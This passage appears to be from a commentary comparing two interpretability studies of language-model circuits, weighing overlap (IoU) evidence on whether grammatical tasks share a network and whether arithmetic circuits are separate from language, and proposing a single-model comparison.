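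Both studies also include tasks that some models often get wrong. OLMo 7B got 42% on the box task, and accuracy on word problems ranged from 11% in Llama 3.1 8B to 37% in the larger Qwen models. Circuits for these tasks may provide little evidence of how a model reaches a correct answer.

### Whether the conclusions conflict

The first team asked whether formal tasks share a network that functional tasks do not use, and the second asked whether arithmetic is separate from language. Both conclusions could be true, because arithmetic could have its own circuits whether or not agreement, pronouns and word categories share one.

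The two papers' results are also closer than their headline claims. The first team found a median IoU 0.04 higher for formal pairs than for mixed pairs and called the difference small. In the Japanese paper, arithmetic pairs exceeded mixed pairs by 0.04 to 0.08, which the second team presented as evidence of separate circuits. Their mixed pairs included the spelling tasks, which use the same expressions as calculation, so the gap between arithmetic and ordinary language tasks may be larger. But two of their four arithmetic tasks are the same calculations in different notation, which raises the arithmetic average. In the three Qwen models, an IoU of about 0.5 for that pair alone would produce the whole difference in averages.

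The choice of categories explains some of the remaining disagreement. The first team's formal tasks range from grammar to word meaning, and a narrower category may be more coherent. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) reports common units for different kinds of syntactic agreement. A model could therefore use the same units for these kinds of agreement without having a network for linguistic form in general.

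The best-supported claim in the two papers is that calculation circuits work for both digits and number words. The evidence that these circuits help little with language is also fairly consistent, although they are weak even on their own task. The broader claim that circuits group by domain is less well supported, because the sentence-parsing circuit transfers well to converting numbers.

A direct comparison would run all the tasks from both studies on one model, using the same cutoffs and reporting a self-overlap figure for each task. Gemma 2 2B is the only model in both studies, but it gets just 67% of the calculations right. Llama 3.1 8B gets 96% right and would be a better choice.
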